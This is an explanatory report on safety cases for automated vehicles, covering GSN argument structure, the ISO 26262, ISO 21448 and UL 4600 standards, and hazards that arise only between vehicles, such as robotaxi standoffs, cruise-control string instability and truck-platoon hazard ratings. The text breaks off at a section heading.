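# Safety cases for autonomous systems whose hazards come from interaction

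## What a safety case is, and the three standards that shape it for vehicles

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of automated vehicles, meaning road vehicles that drive themselves without a human watching the road, now write them too. Three standards shape safety cases for these vehicles: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600.

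Nearly all of that work concerns a single vehicle, but some dangers exist only between vehicles. Two robotaxis (taxis without a driver) can meet at a narrow gap, each give way to the other as designed, and block the street permanently. In this report, an interaction hazard is a potential source of harm that exists only in the joint behaviour of several agents, even if each meets its own specification. Knowing how people build safety cases helps explain why a case can miss such a hazard.

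### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops in time for a pedestrian who crosses at night". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report, an analysis or a log of driving data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and people tend to leave it out. If a car stopped for a dummy in all 500 runs on a test track, somebody still has to explain why the track resembles the streets and why 500 runs are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case for an AI system because it placed evidence directly under the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

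In a real safety case, the top claim is too broad for any single piece of evidence to support, so the author keeps splitting it into smaller claims until a test or analysis can settle each one. Engineers often draw the tree of claims in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains the definition, whose third version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims are called "goals" and appear in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. "Solutions", in circles, point to the evidence. Arrows with solid heads show support, and those with hollow heads link a goal or strategy to the context and assumptions it depends on.

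Here is a very small case for an imaginary robotaxi, with the drawing flattened into a table.

| Label | Element | Text | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The robotaxi is acceptably safe when it carries passengers in its operational design domain | Top |
| C1 | Context | Operational design domain: mapped streets of one city, up to 50 km/h, no snow or ice | Attached to G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each hazard on the robotaxi's hazard list | Under G1 |
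| A1 | Assumption | The hazard list contains every credible hazard | Attached to S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | When the robotaxi gives way, the other road user goes first | Attached to S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The risk from loss of braking is acceptably low | Under S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Fault tree for loss of braking | Under G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The risk from late detection of a pedestrian is acceptably low | Under S1 |
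| Sn2 | Solution | Results of pedestrian tests by day, by night and in rain | Under G3 |
| G4 | Goal | The risk from driving into a closed road is acceptably low | Under S1, not yet developed |

(A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause one unwanted event.) A real case would have hundreds of entries, and G2 alone would branch several times before reaching any evidence. G4 has nothing beneath it yet, so a drawing would mark it with a hollow diamond, the symbol for an undeveloped line of argument.

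Whoever draws this tree asserts that if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, then G1 is true. That is a strong claim, and A1 is its weak point, because if the list lacks a hazard, G2, G3 and G4 can all be true while G1 is false. SCSC use almost the same assumption in their introductory example, and they say that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to show it is true. The drawing does help a critical reader find the step to challenge.

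Much of the trouble with interaction hazards ends up in the assumptions. In GSN, an assumption is by definition a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated, and it applies to the entire argument below the element to which it belongs. A2 therefore applies to the braking claim, the pedestrian claim and everything else, and nobody has to attach a test report to it. It seems safe when the other drivers are human, because if one driver waits, the other usually goes.

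The operational design domain in C1 is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the automated system to work, which can include places, times, weather and speeds. Safety claims have long been limited in this way, but a human used to enforce the limit. A pilot, for example, is supposed to stay out of weather that the aircraft cannot handle. A driverless car has no one on board to do this, so, as Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the system itself must by default refuse trips outside its domain and respond acceptably when conditions change without warning. A safety case that argues only that the system is safe within its domain does not show that it can do these things.

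### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The clearest account of why regulators came to like them is *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), a lecture by Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. He compares the laws that followed two kinds of accident. In 1862, a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, the law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. In 1974, a badly designed modification at a chemical plant in Flixborough released several tonnes of cyclohexane, which exploded. After that explosion and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy, Britain passed regulations in 1984 requiring manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to write a safety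 case.

The mining law prescribed one fix for one failure. Cullen argued that major accidents at chemical plants often come from several factors coinciding. The same combination is unlikely to happen twice, so a rule written to prevent the last accident does little to prevent the next one. The operator therefore has to search for the dangers systematically and show that it controls them. Detailed rules also go out of date and can take responsibility away from the people who run the plant.

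The Piper Alpha oil platform burned on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The regulations followed in 1992. From the end of November 1995, operators could not legally run an offshore installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, had accepted its safety case. An operator that departed from the procedures in its own case could be prosecuted, an arrangement Cullen called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

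HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) cautiously concludes that the regulations worked. Managers in 21 companies mostly supported the idea of safety cases, although only nine of the companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited Cullen's report. HSE estimated the cost to industry at £1.2–1.4 billion up to the end of 1995, and managers complained widely about bureaucracy. The evaluation also reports a substantial reduction in risk, but the study behind that finding used risk figures from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, which is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would have been.

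People still complain that safety cases are bureaucratic. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when a case only rubber-stamps decisions already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers can avoid this by starting the case when development starts and keeping it up to date until the system is retired, so that it can still change the design.

Under the offshore regime, the operator wrote one safety case per installation. Platforms stand far apart, so limiting the argument to a single platform leaves out little. The standards for road vehicles draw a similar boundary around a single vehicle, even though it operates within a few metres of other vehicles.

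### The three standards

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunction, which occurs when electrical or electronic systems fail or behave in ways their designers did not intend, as when a brake controller loses power or a software fault triggers the steering. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), replaced a first edition of 2011 and adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the definition rests on a social judgement and sets no numerical threshold. Developers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and a higher level brings stricter development requirements.

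ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing in the vehicle has broken. It is usually called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The first full edition, published in June 2022, replaced a 2019 preliminary specification (ISO, 2022). ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it works as its designers intended. That assumption is doubtful for a vehicle that has to interpret a street through cameras and radar, because the specification may omit an uncommon road sign or a sensor's range may be too short. ISO 21448 calls such gaps "functional insufficiencies" and the circumstances in which they lead to hazardous behaviour "triggering conditions". It keeps the ISO 26262 definitions of risk and unreasonable risk.

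UL 4600 covers the completeness of the whole safety case. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, issued it for autonomous vehicles in 2020 and published a third edition in March 2023. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), written by a principal contributor, it provides criteria for judging a safety case and does not prescribe any technology, design or layout. It does require an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the developers. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injury. They also note that it bases acceptability on the overall risk of the item (the system that the argument is about), whereas ISO 26262 practice considers one hazard at a time.

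All three standards apply to the example above. The fault tree under G2 is typical ISO 26262 work. The pedestrian tests under G3 belong to ISO 21448, since a camera can miss a pedestrian in the rain without any fault. UL 4600 applies to both areas and supplies long lists of prompts that an assessor can use to check whether the case has left out something like G4 or, worse, never listed it. A developer can use UL 4600 without either ISO standard, but it was designed to be compatible with ISO 26262, and most teams were expected to combine them.

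Standards are binding only when a law or a contract refers to them, and China has now done this for part of this material. 董 (2026), in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, reported in November that three mandatory national standards, on emergency braking, combined driver assistance and automated driving, require a review of functional-safety documents for market entry, alongside track tests and road tests. The three standards refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262. A chip-safety specialist argues in the article that a road test cannot reproduce every failure inside a chip, so passing one does not prove that the car stays safe when the chip fails. The same reasoning is a good defence of safety cases in general.

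Both ISO standards are under revision. A twelve-week ballot on Part 8 (supporting processes) of the draft third edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. A ballot on Part 10 (guidelines) opened the same day. Both drafts still exclude the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing has failed. The second edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), is further from completion. It reached the working-draft stage in July, with the same scope text as the 2022 edition. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 still apply for now. Nothing in the published scopes of the drafts suggests that the standards will extend from single vehicles to groups of vehicles.

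### One vehicle at a time

Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, car makers identify hazards, analyse and reduce the risk of each, and consider the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect one another. Car makers divide the work first by hazard and then by component, and suppliers deliver parts along with the assumptions behind them.

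This handover can work for chips. A chip maker often does not know which car its product will end up in, so it designs for an assumed use and writes the assumptions down. Engineers at one Chinese manufacturer described to 董 how this can fail. A safety manual may be written for a chip monitored by an external watchdog, a separate circuit that catches a hung processor. If the project team uses an internal watchdog instead, the failure figures calculated for the chip no longer hold in that system. The remedy is fairly clear, because the supplier that builds the chip into a control unit has to confirm each assumption, and the car maker is responsible for the vehicle as a whole.

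Two robotaxis from different companies might meet at opposite ends of a street that parked cars have narrowed to a single lane. Each company has a case like the one above, with its own copy of A2. Each car waits for the other to go first. Both cars' brakes and cameras work, neither car has left its operational design domain, and all the evidence in both cases is still good. But A2 is false in both cases, because each car's correct behaviour makes it false for the other. The standoff can become dangerous if an ambulance comes up behind one of the cars. By the time Koopman and Widen wrote, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, although nobody had definitively shown that any of them led to an injury.

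An analyst at either company might think of a hazard that arises between their two robotaxis. ISO 21448 lists other road users among the external sources of hazard, so the analyst could record it there. But the analysis covers one "ego vehicle", the vehicle under study, and treats the second robotaxi as part of its surroundings. Nobody oversees the two companies the way a car maker oversees its chip suppliers, with access to both designs and a duty to check one set of assumptions against the other. If the usual split goes by hazard and by component inside one vehicle, it is unclear where a hazard between two vehicles would appear.

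## How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Analysts need a way to recognise a hazard that arises between two vehicles before they can include it in a safety case. The criterion "neither car did anything wrong" is too loose, because after an accident an investigator can usually find something that one of the cars could have done differently. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger et al., 2024) offers a condition that an analyst can check.

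### A condition for emergence

Their subject is groups of agents (robots, vehicles or programs) that each decide what to do from what they can observe. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ be the policies of $N$ agents, and $\pi$ the joint behaviour when all of them run together. A specification $F$ is a test with two possible verdicts, true and false. A property is emergent when

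$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent satisfies $F$ on its own. If $F$ means "gets through the narrow gap", the right-hand side is true because each robotaxi gets through alone, but the left-hand side is false because together they wait forever.

A group can also pass a test that one of its members fails, as when two robots lift a crate that neither could lift alone. This behavior is emergent too, but it is welcome. An interaction hazard exists only when every agent passes, the group fails, and the failure could hurt somebody.

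In a safety case, it makes sense to count a hazard as emergent only when it comes from things that respond to one another, such as vehicles and people. Altmann and colleagues note that one could also model the environment as an agent, but that is too broad for this purpose. A car skidding on ice would then be an emergent effect of the car and the ice, and nearly every driving hazard would qualify.

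Their account of the cause starts with a global specification, $F^*$, which describes what people want from the whole group. Designers can rarely program a group directly from $F^*$. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, and designers can simulate the result of a set of actions but cannot work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each agent. So they write a local specification for each agent and hope that meeting all of them will satisfy $F^*$. A programming team or a learning algorithm then produces a policy for each local specification.

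Errors can enter at both steps. Errors at the second step are common in all software, where products fall short of their specifications. Interaction hazards come from the first step. On a street, $F^*$ might be "nobody gets hurt and traffic keeps moving", while each car's local rule is "never enter a gap that another vehicle may be about to enter". Two cars can follow the local rule perfectly and still bring the street to a halt.

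Altmann and colleagues connect this to ISO 21448, which counts an insufficient specification as a functional insufficiency. But they assume a designer who has $F^*$ in mind and splits it up. No such designer exists when two companies' cars share a street. Traffic law comes closest to a shared $F^*$, but it was written for human drivers, who can wave each other through.

### Two agents and one door

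To show the effect, Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds in which two agents move up, down, left or right. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target it reaches. Some agents were planners, which computed a short route through the targets as if the other agent were not there. Others learned by trial and error. The learners trained separately and met only in the evaluation, much as machines from different vendors would.

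In one world, the agents had to collect five coins between them. One agent started at an equal distance from two coins. If it chose the one closer to its partner, the partner got there first, and the same thing happened at each later coin. The losing agent trailed behind for the whole run and collected nothing, and the job took 20 steps. This wasted effort but did no other damage. The researchers then tested 20 random layouts of 2 to 12 coins, and the same pattern appeared in 15 of them.

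The other world had two rooms joined by a single doorway, with each agent's target in the opposite room. Both agents started the same distance from the doorway, so they arrived together and blocked each other until the program stopped the run after 30 steps, and neither collected anything.

The researchers fixed both worlds without letting the agents communicate. For the planners, they set a higher penalty for crossing some cells than others, which broke the tie between the routes. For the learners at the doorway, they gave one agent an extra cell to visit first. All the agents then reached their targets, in an average of 13 steps for the learners and 16.8 for the planners.

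These are toy worlds, and at the doorway only six of the learners' ten training runs converged. One repair, a two-step detour by one agent, was enough to prevent the blockage, so a tester who started the agents at unequal distances might never have seen it.

### Five mechanisms

Agents that pass alone can fail together in at least five ways.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example on the road |
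|---|---|---|
| Conflicting plans | Each plan is safe only if the other agent does not carry out its own | Cars in the left and right lanes of a motorway move into the same empty space in the middle lane |
| Mutual waiting | Each agent waits for another to act first | Two robotaxis give way to each other at a narrow gap |
| Amplification along a chain | Each agent reacts a little more strongly than the one ahead of it | A line of cars turns a small slowdown into a stop |
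| Overload of something shared | Each agent makes a modest demand on something that cannot serve all of them at once | Every robotaxi in a district detours around a closed road through the same side street |
| The same error made by many copies | Identical agents misjudge one situation in the same way at the same time | Dozens of cars with the same software stop at the same unusual signal |

Mutual waiting is easy to miss because nothing collides. Computer scientists distinguish a safety property, which is a claim that something bad never happens, from a liveness property, which is a claim that something good eventually happens. Two cars that wait for each other forever satisfy the safety property "the cars never touch" but violate the liveness property "each car eventually gets through". If a safety case contains only safety properties, all its claims can be true even when no car ever moves.

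The missing claim is hard to write. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, points out that "eventually" can be too weak, since people usually want "reasonably soon", and too strong, since the goal is sometimes out of reach, as when a delivery depends on a closed bridge. A robotaxi company would have to set a time limit in seconds and list the exceptions.

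The last row of the table is a borderline case. If a software bug makes a car run a red light, a thousand copies of that car have a thousand component faults with a common cause, and each is dangerous by itself. Copying creates an interaction hazard when one affected car would be harmless but many together do damage. For example, a single robotaxi that stops and asks a remote operator for advice is a nuisance, but when many asked at once during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, overload and copying occurred together.

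### Faults, human errors and a rear-end collision

A component fault does not meet the condition. If a car's brake controller loses power, the verdict on that car is false regardless of who else is on the road or how many vehicles crash into it. One can apply the condition by replacing the other agent with the kind the designers had in mind. The brakes would still be faulty, but the standoff at the narrow gap will usually disappear if an ordinary human driver replaces one of the robotaxis.

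The test is harder to apply when people are involved. Suppose a human driver runs into the back of an automated car that has just braked hard. If the driver was reading a phone, this is ordinary human error. If the car braked for a shadow it mistook for an obstacle, the fault is a shortcoming in the car of a kind already named in ISO 21448. But suppose the car braked firmly, as designed, for a pedestrian standing close to the kerb, when most human drivers would only have eased off the accelerator. The driver behind was paying attention and kept the usual distance, but still could not stop.

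Whether this collision reveals an interaction hazard depends on what the specification requires of the human driver. For a safety case, it is better to require only that the driver behave as attentive, competent drivers ordinarily do. Both the car and the driver behind met what was required of them by that standard and still collided, so the collision does reveal an interaction hazard. A stricter specification could require drivers always to leave enough room to stop, whatever the car in front does. The driver behind would then have failed by definition, and no collision of this type could count as an interaction hazard. That rule may be a sensible way to settle who pays, but it is a poor choice for a safety case, because the developer knows that people follow too closely, and the passengers get hurt regardless of who was at fault.

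An analyst therefore has to write a specification for the human as well as the car. A single crash rarely shows which description fits. To find out, the developer would need to know whether people run into its cars more often than into human-driven cars on the same streets.

Real incidents can mix the categories. On 3 November 2026, a passenger in a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, posted photographs of what he called a "Robotaxi standoff" in Austin, Texas. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, a Waymo robotaxi had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, and a second Waymo had come up behind. The wrong turn, if the passenger described it correctly, was one car's own mistake and did not depend on any interaction. The standoff that followed looks more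 like mutual waiting. The first Waymo kept the Cybercab from driving forward, and the second, which had only queued behind it, kept it from reversing. The account rests on one passenger's posts, which do not establish how long the cars stood there or who got them moving.

A standoff on another Austin street a few days earlier is a clearer example. A Waymo met a robotaxi from Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, on a narrow road with parked cars on both sides, and a Cybercab became involved as well. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) relays the account of the person who filmed it, in which the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, moved forward again and backed up again. Computer scientists call this a "livelock", in which agents keep adjusting to one another but make no progress, whereas in a deadlock nobody moves. An automatic detector that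 looks only for stationary cars would miss this standoff.

No car in the video made an obvious mistake, such as turning into the wrong lane. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) suggests that developers trained these vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, and that they now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. That is plausible, though a short video cannot confirm it. Opportunities for such encounters are growing. If two companies in one city both double their fleets, the number of possible pairs with one car from each company quadruples.

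### How a small slowdown grows

Amplification along a chain is the mechanism engineers understand best, because they can reduce it to one number and measure it on a test track. Most of the evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one in front. A human still watches the road, so these cars are not automated vehicles, but automated vehicles also have to follow other cars.

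Imagine a line of identical cars at a steady speed. The lead car slows by an amount $A_0$ and then recovers. The first follower slows by $A_1$, and the ratio $g = A_1/A_0$ is the gain. The second follower reacts to the first in the same way, so it slows by $gA_1 = g^2A_0$, and for the $n$th follower

$$A_n = g^n A_0$$

If each car slows 1.2 times as much as the car ahead (a gain of 1.2), ten followers multiply the slowdown by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, so a 5 mph drop in speed at the front becomes a 31 mph drop at the back. With a gain of 0.9, the same drop shrinks to less than 2 mph. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances fade as they travel backwards and string unstable if they can grow.

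Even a well-built car can have a gain above 1. A follower reacts slightly late when its leader slows, and the gap between them shrinks in the meantime. If the gap is then too short for the new speed, the follower has to drive slower than its leader for a while to reopen it. The next car back therefore faces a larger drop in speed than the first follower did. A car that keeps a longer time gap (the time it needs to cover the distance to the car in front) can absorb the same delay.

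The model that Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used makes this exact. Leaving out its sensor delay for the moment, the acceleration of car $i$ is

$$\dot v_i = k_1(s_i - \eta - t_h v_i) + k_2(v_{i-1} - v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the car's speed, $s_i$ its distance to the car in front, $\eta$ the distance it wants at a standstill and $t_h$ the time gap it tries to keep. The constant $k_1$ sets how strongly it corrects a wrong distance, and $k_2$ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. If the car in front speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm of frequency $\omega$, the follower does the same, with a gain given by

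$$g(\omega)^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_1 t_h + k_2)^2\omega^2}$$

For string stability the gain must not exceed 1 at any frequency. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves $\omega^2 + k_1^2t_h^2 + 2k_1k_2t_h \geq 2k_1$. Slow rhythms are the hardest to satisfy, so one can set $\omega$ to zero and divide by $k_1$:

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \geq 2$$

This is a special case of the general condition in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025). The paper also gives the condition for local stability, meaning that a single car settles down again behind a leader at constant speed. In this model, any positive $k_1$, $k_2$ and $t_h$ satisfy it. So every sensible setting passes the test with one follower, but many of those settings fail in a long line. The condition of Altmann and colleagues describes the same pattern, and here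 there is also a formula for when it occurs.

For one car at its shortest following distance, Gunter and colleagues estimated $k_1 = 0.052$, $k_2 = 0.338$ and $t_h = 0.82$ seconds. The left-hand side of the stability condition is then about 0.59, far below the required 2. With the same reaction strengths, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, and the sensor delay makes the requirement stricter. ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, uses time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds.

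### What happens on real roads

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. A lead car drove set patterns of speed changes while the test car followed under cruise control, and satellite receivers recorded their positions and speeds over more than 1,200 miles. Because the manufacturers' control software is secret, the researchers fitted the model above, including its delay, to each car's recorded behaviour. In the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

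They then checked the result on the road with seven identical cars following a lead vehicle at 50 mph. When the lead vehicle slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one before it. The last one fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, and the system handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The hazard is that a driver who has been letting the car control its speed suddenly has to take over during heavy braking, because a vehicle seven cars ahead slowed slightly.

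In a simulation of the same test, the last car never dropped below about 33 mph, so the fitted models probably understate the instability. Some simulated lines of other car models ended in collisions, but the simulations did not include real cars' emergency braking systems, and the researchers warn against taking those results literally.

Later tests mostly gave the same result. Korbmacher and colleagues review two track trials in which the cars showed string instability, one with five cars from four manufacturers at AstaZero in Sweden and one with ten cars at ZalaZONE in Hungary. Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring almost 500 km on public roads. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that the cars risked colliding. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) report in *Stability Issues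 in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that at short distances current systems may even fail a simpler requirement, that a finite line of cars settles down behind its leader.

One weakness of the original study was that it relied on a fitted model. El-Baklish, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024), in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, avoided this by estimating the gain directly from the AstaZero and ZalaZONE recordings. They too concluded that commercial cruise control is string unstable, and found that gains were consistently lower at the longest time gap. When humans drove the cars at AstaZero, 87.5% of the estimated gains were below 1.

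The comparison with humans is less settled than that figure suggests. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, put 25 human drivers in a line in Hefei, China, and no wave of congestion formed. They had no recording of an equally long line of cars on cruise control, so they simulated one with the parameters from Gunter and colleagues, and six separate bands of slow traffic formed. They think that people damp disturbances by leaving disproportionately more room at higher speeds, and that identical machines can synchronise their errors because they respond identically. But this compares real people with a model of 2018 cars. In a 2008 experiment, which Korbmacher and colleagues also describe, 22 human drivers followed a circular track and a traffic jam formed with no obvious cause. Gunter and colleagues left open whether cruise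 control might amplify disturbances less than people do.

Newer cars may do better. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared electric and combustion cars under adaptive cruise control, using 326 leader-follower pairs from European tests. The electric cars varied their speed less and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. However, the recordings come from a database published in 2021, and only 57 of the followers had combustion engines. The study also only compares the two types, and a car can be smoother than another while its gain is still above 1.

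Engineers know several ways to lower the gain. In November 2022 the CIRCLES project put 100 specially controlled cars into traffic, and a controller trained with reinforcement learning reduced stop-and-go waves. Cars that signal their braking to each other by radio can stay string stable at much shorter distances. The simplest remedy is a longer time gap, but that reduces road capacity and, as El-Baklish and colleagues note, may tempt other drivers to cut in. Korbmacher and colleagues blame the instability of commercial systems on manufacturers who put their own customers' comfort first. Those customers notice a smooth ride and a gap that nobody cuts into, while a gain above 1 affects the drivers further back, who may have bought a different make of car.

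## Rating hazards under ISO 26262 when several vehicles are involved

In the cruise-control tests, seven working cars turned a small dip in speed into heavy braking at the back of the line. Under ISO 26262, an engineer would record that hazard in the concept phase, before detailed design begins. There the developer defines the item, lists its hazards, rates them, and writes a safety goal for each hazard whose rating requires one. An interaction hazard can be lost from the analysis at any of the first three steps.

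### Items and hazards

*A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues, 2021) quotes ISO 26262's definition of an item as a system or combination of systems that "implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level". Automatic braking fits this definition, but settling which of two robotaxis goes first through a narrow gap does not, because neither car can do it alone. An analyst who follows the wording closely therefore never considers how that function might fail.

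ISO 26262 defines a hazard even more narrowly, as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior of the item" (as worded in Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021, *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems*). Both robotaxis at the gap behave as designed, so their standoff is not a hazard in this sense, even if it delays an ambulance.

The usual way of searching for hazards has the same limit, because it looks for departures from what the designers intended. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each function of the item and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For example, "brake" combined with "less" gives a truck that brakes too weakly. Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* for ENSEMBLE, an EU-funded project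 on platoons, which are lines of trucks that drive close together and coordinate by radio. ENSEMBLE's platoons mix trucks of different brands. None of the guide words leads to the case where a vehicle gives way, as intended, to a car that is also giving way.

The team then combines each hazard with a driving situation to get a hazardous event, such as brake failure on a motorway. If the event's rating is high enough, the team writes a safety goal to prevent it and breaks the goal down into functional safety requirements for particular components. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves.

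### From three ratings to an ASIL

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation), and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), by share of operating time | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
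| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | At least 90% of drivers avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% of drivers avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% | (no such class) |

The standard gives the ASIL in a lookup table, but adding the class numbers for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) gives the same result when none of them is 0. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives QM (quality management), which means the developer's ordinary quality process is enough. A fatal crash (S3) that few drivers could avoid (C3) in everyday driving (E4) therefore gets ASIL D.

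Pezzano and colleagues also write out the idea of risk behind the ratings. Risk is a function of severity, controllability and the frequency $f$ of the hazardous event, where

$$f = E \times \lambda$$

and $\lambda$ is the failure rate of the item. Analysts leave $\lambda$ out when they rate a hazard, because the purpose of the ASIL is to make the developer bring $\lambda$ down afterwards. This works well for brakes. In an interaction hazard nothing fails, so $\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives a frequency of zero, however often the two robotaxis meet. An engineer who gave the standoff an ASIL anyway would learn how strictly to guard against faults, which is no help when there is no fault.

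The standoff would probably not get an ASIL. Two stationary cars injure nobody directly, which suggests a severity rating of S0, even though a patient who is in neither car is harmed later.

### One platoon hazard, rated twice

Suppose a lead truck brakes at 5 m/s² from 90 km/h, but its radio fails to send the braking message to the truck behind. The following truck has no driver, keeps a time gap of 0.3 seconds and relies on that message. These ratings are illustrative, but the platoon ratings match those Pezzano and colleagues give to a driverless following truck that fails to slow down.

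| | Item: the lead truck | Item: the platoon |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: the truck stops as its driver wants, and ordinary traffic does not need the message | S3: the following truck hits it, and both may leave their lane |
| Exposure | E4: motorway driving | E4: motorway driving |
| Controllability | C0: drivers behind see the brake lights | C3: the following truck has no driver, and others nearby have little time |
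| Result | No ASIL | ASIL D |

Only exposure stays the same. The fault is identical in both columns, but in the first column its consequences fall outside the item.

Pezzano and colleagues choose S3 because a collision inside the platoon can push trucks into other lanes, where they may hit other vehicles. They choose this rating even though a shorter gap makes the first impact less severe. At 90 km/h, a gap of 0.3 seconds is 7.5 metres. If the first truck brakes and the second does not, they collide after about 1.7 seconds at a relative speed of about 31 km/h. With a gap of 1.4 seconds, Pezzano and colleagues calculate an impact at about 66 km/h, because the trucks' speeds have longer to diverge.

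The maker of the following truck could also analyse that truck alone. The maker would list "fails to slow down" and arrive at ASIL D as well, but would treat the missing message as a bad input from outside. The natural remedy would be a radar good enough to make the message unnecessary. This is a sound way to build a truck, but it may require a longer gap between the trucks, and the very short gap is what made the platoon attractive.

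ENSEMBLE analysed two kinds of platoon, and the results show how much a rating depends on what the analyst counts as outside the item. In the simpler kind, every truck has a driver and the gap is at least 1.4 seconds. If a follower gets no message about braking ahead, the calculated impact speeds range from 41 to 82 km/h. Pezzano and colleagues still rate these events S0 because they assume that each truck's emergency braking system, which is separate from the platooning function, will always prevent the collision. Only 2 of the 43 cases they examined received an ASIL. For the other kind, which has driverless followers, they examined 208 cases and wrote 16 safety goals, 10 of them at ASIL D. The project drove the first kind on public roads with trucks of several brands but studied the second only on paper.

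### When nobody is driving the vehicle behind

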